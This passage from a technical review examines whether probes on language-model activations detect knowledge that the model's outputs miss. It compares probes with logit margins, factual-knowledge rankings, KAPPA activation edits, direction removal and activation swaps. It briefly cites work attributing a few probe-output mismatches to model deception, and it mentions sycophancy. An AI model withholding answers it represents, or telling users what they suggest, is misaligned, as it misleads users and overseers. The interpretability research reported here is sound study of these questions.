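The 8B model's free answers look worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. If these are counted as wrong, the gap between the free answers and a probe is about ten points, most of it due to the model not following the answer format.

The probe's lead at 8B has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.0189, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. At 4B, the probe correctly judged 52 (63.4 percent) of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the model's, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

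### Checking that the verdict depends on the premises

A probe could also detect false conclusions just because they sound less plausible. Villuri and colleagues tested this by probing Qwen3-0.6B on the conclusions alone, and on conclusions preceded by the premises of a different argument. The AUC was 0.817 without premises, 0.828 with the wrong premises and 0.962 with the matching ones. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) therefore remained without premises.

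The share varies with the type of false conclusion. When a rule created the false conclusion by negating the true one, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. When the false conclusion used the same words but swapped their roles, the conclusion alone gave 0.592 and the full prompt 0.915. The probe evidently responds to the premises in these cases, although there were only 46 such cases. The margin may also reflect plausibility, so its AUC of 0.887 is not a reliable measure of how well the model checks logic.

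A second task removes plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of another series with the same number of moves. A probe given only the stated position has an AUC of exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

| Task for Qwen3-0.6B | AUC of margin | AUC of probe |
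|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Ant, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Ant, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On short paths, the margin is hardly better than guessing, so a new threshold could not help much, yet the probe's lead is larger than on the logic task. The probe is unlikely to have compared the positions itself. If the activation contained the true coordinate $x$ and the stated coordinate $y$ as separate weighted sums, a linear probe could only compute $ax + by$. This sum has the same average for true and false statements because the false positions are true endpoints of other paths. Telling the statements apart requires something like the distance between $x$ and $y$, which the model must have at least begun to compute. This is better evidence than the logic task provides that the activations contain a verdict missing from the output, but the signal is weak.

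### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers carry no information about the truth:

| Explanation | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Expected remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only methods that use the activations |
| Undetected | Low | Low | None, since there is no signal to recover |

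A real case can combine these categories. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, but the probe also has a small lead that no threshold can remove. Calling that lead "concealed" assumes that it comes from the model, but a probe can also gain a lead by combining information itself or by learning surface cues. "Undetected" is the more careful term for the last case, because a nonlinear probe might succeed where a linear one finds nothing.

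Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model has eight billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues leave open whether the probe, the margin and the answers would rank in the same order on natural questions, where the correct labels are less certain.

### When the model writes its own answer

The comparison with the margin requires a fixed pair of answer words. If the model writes its answer freely, a probe can also use information in the answer's text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

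When answers were graded by keyword overlap, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. The difference grew when two strong language models graded the answers instead. For the 4B model, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict grading, and 0.970 and 0.837 under lenient grading. The tested models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see. Grading by keyword overlap had also marked many wrong answers as correct, and the share of correct answers dropped from 15.7 to 5.5 percent under strict grading.

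*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe on written-out reasoning beat a classifier with eleven text features, but by less than the margin the study had set as meaningful. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved predictions.

The entropy of the model's output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, is another baseline that takes little compute. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which of 135 families of physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe's AUC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141. It was 0.11 higher than that of a word-frequency classifier, so a study that compared the probe only with a text classifier would have reported a clear success.

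### Hidden knowledge of facts

*Inside-Out* reports a much larger gap on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers to the same question. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, and $S$ is the score, then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

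$K$ is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are specific and hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64 percent of questions. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

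Three scores used only the output:

- the probability that the model would write the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), for which the prompt shows a proposed answer and asks the model to reply A for correct or B for incorrect

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model has information about a subject instead of which answer is right.

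The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four relations. Its relative lead over the best output score, which was always P(True), averaged 40 percent. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of 76 percent. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, and ranked five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct.

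In 9 percent of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure drops to 7.2 percent when the count also requires that no other wording of the correct answer appeared and that the answer's output probability was below 1 percent.

The way the researchers sampled wrong answers for training may have helped the probe. They used a setting that makes unlikely words much more common. If some of the answers came out garbled, the probe could have learned to prefer tidy names, like the correct answers that the researchers later added from a database. Training a classifier on the text of the same questions and answers would help test this.

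The probe improved accuracy modestly when it could choose only among answers the model had produced. It chose correctly on 23.7 percent of questions, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable answer and 22.0 percent for the most frequent one. When the correct answer was added to the candidates wherever the model had not produced it, the probe reached 32.0 percent. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that choosing answers with a probe was hardly better than taking the most frequent one, and that its probe did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

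### What would settle the disagreement

Villuri and colleagues claim that "most of what prior work calls 'hidden knowledge' is already in the output logits". But a misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. They compare answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score leaves $K$ unchanged.

They also compared the probe with an output margin. P(True) uses only the logits for A and B, and it rises whenever the difference between them does:

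$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

It therefore ranks answers exactly as the margin $z_A - z_B$ would. The two studies disagree about how much a probe outperforms such a margin. On the logic task, the probe's relative lead was about 9 percent at 0.6B parameters and less than 1 percent at 8B. On facts, it was 14 to 57 percent in models of seven to nine billion parameters. The measures differ slightly because Villuri and colleagues rank conclusions from different arguments together.

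One possible reason is that the premises of a logic problem are in the prompt, while a fact has to come from the model's memory. *Masked by Consensus* offers some support for this. It compared a model's own activations with another model's on questions that exactly one of the two got right. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that activations contain information about a model's own memory, but that information concerns whether the model will succeed, not which answer is correct.

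The choice of letters in P(True) may also affect the comparison. Villuri and colleagues found that margins can fail badly when arbitrary letters stand for the two verdicts. With "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Gekhman and colleagues used "A" for correct, and P(True) was still their best output score, so it can't have failed this completely. But a milder problem with the letters would lower P(True)'s performance and make the probe's lead look larger.

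An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both methods on the same factual questions with the same prompt. Researchers would score each answer by the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, and by the margin between two letters, using both assignments of letters to answers. They would then train a probe on the activation at the same position. If the YES–NO margin nearly matched the probe, much of the gap would have come from the use of letters. If the probe still outperformed the output scores on relations absent from its training, and neither a text classifier nor a probe on another model's activations could match it, the case for hidden factual knowledge would be much stronger. Ranking each valid conclusion against its own false version would make the logic results comparable.

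A further test is possible because a model may produce the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples under other conditions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing out reasoning let models reach correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models trained for reasoning used it to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the study classed as encoded but not directly known, and 5 to 15 percent of the others. Researchers could let Gemma reason about the questions where the probe ranks a never-sampled answer first, and about equally hard questions where it doesn't. If reasoning produced the correct answer much more often for the first group, the probe would have identified something that the model can use.

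Even a confirmed gap would not show that the model is withholding the correct answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributed most mismatches between probes and model outputs to the two reaching their predictions in different ways, and only a few to deception. Recognising a correct answer and writing one may also depend on different processes.

### Attaching the right letter

The margins in Qwen3-4B are reversed, and changing the threshold cannot correct this. An AUC of 0.03 is as informative as one of 0.97, because reversing the margins would rank nearly all pairs correctly. The model evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the answer letters. Researchers who compared a probe only with this margin would have concluded that the model's verdict was only in the activations, although it was also in the logits with the wrong sign.

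The same kind of error can occur with multiple-choice questions. Wong and colleagues concluded that models select an option before they attach its letter. If a model selects the correct option but attaches the wrong letter, its answer is wrong, though a probe trained to predict the option's place in the list may be right. Comparing letter logits can't reveal this, but asking the model to answer in words often can.

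Wong and colleagues also trained probes at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. They trained the probes on school science questions and applied them, without retraining, to prompts that state an object's colour and ask for it. From the middle layers on, the option with the highest probe score was always the model's choice. This supports the idea of a general "correct answer" feature, a direction in the activations that marks good options as the model reads them. But the labels were the model's own choices, so the feature could equally mark whatever the model is going to choose, right or wrong.

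The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that such a feature can't account for all multiple-choice answering. A model processes text in order, so the activation at an option can't depend on anything that comes later. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the first option is neither right nor wrong until the second appears. And if the options come before the question, the activations at the options can't encode which one is correct.

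The post's author tested Llama 3 models with the question placed before or after the options. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6 percent of easy science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8 percent when it came last. In three combinations of model and task, the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that contributed most directly to the correct letter were nearly the same in both orders. The author concludes that these models mainly use some mechanism other than a correct-answer feature, even when such a feature would be possible.

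That conclusion may go too far. Heads that act directly on the output could only be fetching the letter after other parts of the model have chosen an option, and those parts could differ between the two orders. The author acknowledges that the analysis would miss such indirect effects. On this reading, the result fits Wong and colleagues' finding that choosing the content and attaching the letter are separate steps.

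Putting the question last is also a control for probes that read activations at the options. Those activations then contain no information about the question, so any accuracy the probe still has must come from the options.

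## What changing the activations can show

Most of the tests described so far read a model's activations without changing them. Park and colleagues offer evidence that moving the activations along a probe's directions can make the model answer correctly. A defender of hidden knowledge can argue that the model must therefore have had the answer already, but the edit may have supplied the answer instead.

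### Writing the probe's choice into the model

Their method, KAPPA, uses both probes from the same layer. It makes the smallest change to the activation that sets the prediction probe's scores, $W_P h + b_P$, to $\alpha$ times the knowledge probe's scores, $W_K h + b_K$:

$$h' = h + W_P^\top (W_P W_P^\top)^{-1}\big[\alpha\,(W_K h + b_K) - (W_P h + b_P)\big]$$

The table shows an invented example with $\alpha = 30$, the value the researchers used when they edited a single layer.

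| Scores | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probe | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Prediction probe before the edit | −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Prediction probe after the edit | 3 | 12 | −6 | −9 |

The prediction probe's top option changes from 3 to 2, which is also the knowledge probe's top option. Multiplying by 30 makes the edit favour the top option more strongly but doesn't change which option comes first.

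On TruthfulQA, editing six consecutive layers with $\alpha = 10$ raised Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1 percent.

The gains show that the prediction probe found directions that influence the model's choice, but not where the correct answers came from. The formula works the same way with any four numbers in place of the knowledge scores. A model that followed the edit would get every question right if the numbers came from the answer key, and would do as well as a text classifier if they came from one that had never seen the activations. So a probe that had learned that denials tend to be true, or that worked out the answer itself, would produce the same kind of gain.

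The edit also carries the probe's mistakes into the model's answers. On GSM8k, where Qwen3 14B is more accurate than its knowledge probe, editing one layer raised agreement between the model and the probe from 63.5 to 73.8 percent but lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5 to 53.0 percent.

A common control is to push the activations in a random direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for instance, compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along a random direction at right angles to it. This control can show that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general, but it doesn't test whether the probe's predictions came from the model.

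Park and colleagues also checked whether KAPPA simply raises the logit of an answer symbol. At the edited layers, the prediction probe's directions are about 65 to 70 degrees from the unembedding rows for the symbols, so the edit seems to work through later layers. This is evidence about how the edit reaches the output, but the option still comes from the knowledge probe.

### Transfer to other datasets and to free answers

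If a probe had only learned regularities of one benchmark, using it to edit activations should not help on another. Park and colleagues found that most transfers between datasets had little effect, but some between similar datasets worked. Edits using probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement with a knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, and edits using probes trained on BBH-NLP raised it by 4.8 points on GSM8k. However, this agreement can rise while accuracy falls, as happened with Qwen3 14B.

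They also looked at which answers changed from wrong to right. When they applied probes trained on arithmetic or logical puzzles to BBH-NLP, the gains were mostly in reasoning subtasks, such as working out dates. On subtasks such as recommending films, correct answers lost tended to outnumber those gained. This pattern is evidence against the probes relying on cues specific to one answer key. It is weaker evidence against the probes doing part of the task themselves, because a useful way of combining information could also transfer to similar tasks. A preference for guarded answers could likewise help on both TruthfulQA and BBQ.

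In the other test, Qwen 2.5 7B answered without seeing any options while the researchers applied a one-layer edit at every token, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA and from 89.7 to 89.9 percent on BBQ-Age, and fell from 91.6 to 90.7 percent on GSM8k.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to explain as copying an option number, because the questions had no options. But for the same reason, it isn't clear what information the edit adds. It may make the model more cautious or more inclined to deny things, which would help on a benchmark of popular errors. The gain is also small, at about 20 more correct answers even if the test used all of TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions. Computing the edit from one question and applying it to another would test for a general shift. If accuracy rose as much, the edit's effect would not depend on anything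 the model had represented about the particular question.

### Removing a direction

The opposite intervention deletes information. Researchers remove the activation's component along the probe's direction and measure how much worse the model performs. They often take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model depends on the information the probe reads, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

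*Refit the Probe* argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place. Suppose an activation contains the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. The value is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

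The study trained small models to track a changing state, then trained new probes after removing one direction from the activations. In 58 of 60 models, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. On a task about nested brackets, removing the direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third in some cases, even though a new probe read the answer as well as before.

A stronger test is to remove one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random directions. On the two tasks without brackets, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9 percent of the accuracy above chance. Removing the larger set eliminated 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random sets eliminated at most 3.9 percent.

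Even this test can miss information. In one model, a new probe scored 51.4 percent after 23 directions were removed, where chance was 50 percent, but the model still solved the task. The value may have survived in a nonlinear form. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the removal was mostly incomplete even after 256 directions. On the bracket task, removing that many random directions did considerable damage by itself.

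Removal has two further limitations when researchers are looking for hidden answers. First, a drop in performance doesn't show that the model had the answer, because thorough removal also deletes the information from which a probe could compute it. In the earlier addition example, researchers would have to delete the representations of both numbers to stop every linear probe from predicting the hundreds digit. The model would then fail at addition whether or not it had ever represented the total. Second, when the model already gets a question wrong, removal can't make a correct output wrong, so it mainly tests what the model uses when it succeeds.

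In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) divided a truth probe's direction into smaller parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned features. In Gemma 2 9B, removing features important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of outputs. Removing the same number of features changed 6 percent when they were important only to the probe, and 1 percent when they were chosen at random. The probe evidently combined features that the model uses with others that it hardly uses.

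### Edits that are the same for every question

An edit that is the same for every question can't supply the answer to a particular one. Park and colleagues tested such an edit for comparison. They took the difference between the model's average activations on prompts ending in the correct option symbol and on prompts ending in a wrong one, then added this fixed vector at one layer. The table shows percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, with KAPPA also applied at one layer.

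| Model | Model alone | Fixed vector | KAPPA, α = 30 | KAPPA, α = 80 | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 85.8 |

The fixed vector did better than KAPPA with $\alpha = 30$ on every model except Llama, but KAPPA with $\alpha = 80$ did better than the vector on all five models. The vector's gains are more interesting in one respect, because the vector doesn't indicate whether option 2 or option 4 is correct and the model must therefore distinguish the options itself.

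However, the researchers built the vector from the answer key, so it could still strengthen a general preference for denials. It could also reduce the model's preference for a particular symbol, much as a new threshold does for YES and NO. Testing the vector on questions with reversed surface cues, and comparing its effect with that of adding constants to the symbols' logits, would help rule out these explanations.

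*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instead builds its vector by contrasting the same questions with and without a user's incorrect suggestion. The researchers use separate questions to choose the layer and strength that most increase the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the suggested answer's score. The vector represents the effect of a suggestion rather than typical features of correct answers. But the margin can rise just because the suggested answer's score falls, so the correct answer should also have to score higher than the remaining options.

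By contrast, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a test that uses the true label to determine whether to add or subtract the vector. The paper calls this an oracle because the edit contains the answer. Success would have shown only that the direction can control the output.

Applying the same edit to a model's activations on every question often fails to improve its answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried seven ways of constructing such an edit, including using the probe's weights and training an adapter to raise the correct answer's logit. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the evaluations were small. A failure doesn't show that the model lacked the answer, because different questions may need different edits.

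A large edit can also produce the right output without recreating anything the model normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied fixed vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating into Spanish, when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. The vectors worked, but they were 77 times as large as the natural difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts in a Qwen model, and 26 times as large in a Llama model. Scaled down to the natural size, they had less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing the final token's activation at the same layer and all later ones. KAPPA's large multipliers may have the same problem, although the size of an edit also depends on the scale of the probes' scores.

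### Swapping activations between matched questions

Swapping avoids unnatural values by taking them from another run of the same model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used prompts about people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. For a direction $v$ of length one, they gave one person's activation the value that another person's has along $v$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

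If the model uses $v$ for the birth year, the edit should move the decade it predicts toward the other person's. The average squared error was 13.7 with an ordinary linear probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 with a probe trained under a penalty on large weights. Yet the ordinary probe predicted birth years better on the training prompts, accounting for about 93 percent of the variance compared with 75 percent for the penalized probe.

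The formula for the probe's weights explains how this can happen. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations along that direction, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction in which activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Swapping its natural values then changes almost nothing. Even the better probe left a typical error of about 2.7 decades, so one direction at one layer gave only partial control.

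For multiple-choice questions, researchers would need pairs that differ in little except the correct answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with a model's answers on such pairs, which ask whether one thing causes another and then the reverse. Researchers could first swap activations along the knowledge probe's directions within pairs that the model gets right. If this changes the answers, it would show that the model uses those directions. Researchers could then check whether the same directions point to the correct option on questions the model gets wrong. If they do, something else has probably outweighed them. This would be better evidence for an overridden answer than KAPPA's gain, because it doesn't rely on amplifying the probe's prediction.

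Swapping whole activations is less specific. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the activations of individual objects could change the predicted count, although these activations contained only weak traces of the total. The swap could have changed information the model uses to compute the count. The source of the activation also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the inserted activation came from a run in which the model had already been reasoning about the question.

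The most convincing edits change an intermediate value and leave the model to compute the answer from it. Shih and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves. They edited the activation to represent a different current state, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited one in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. The edit didn't contain the final answer, so the model must have computed it from the edited state.

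This model had learned to write out each state, and the rule for the next state was known. Exam questions rarely have such a rule, but some have a usable intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. Researchers can also change which symbol stands for which answer. When Shih and colleagues did this with their fixed task vectors, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the vectors' effect did not reverse to match. Part of the effect was tied to particular output words, so the vectors were not simply strengthening a general signal for the correct answer.
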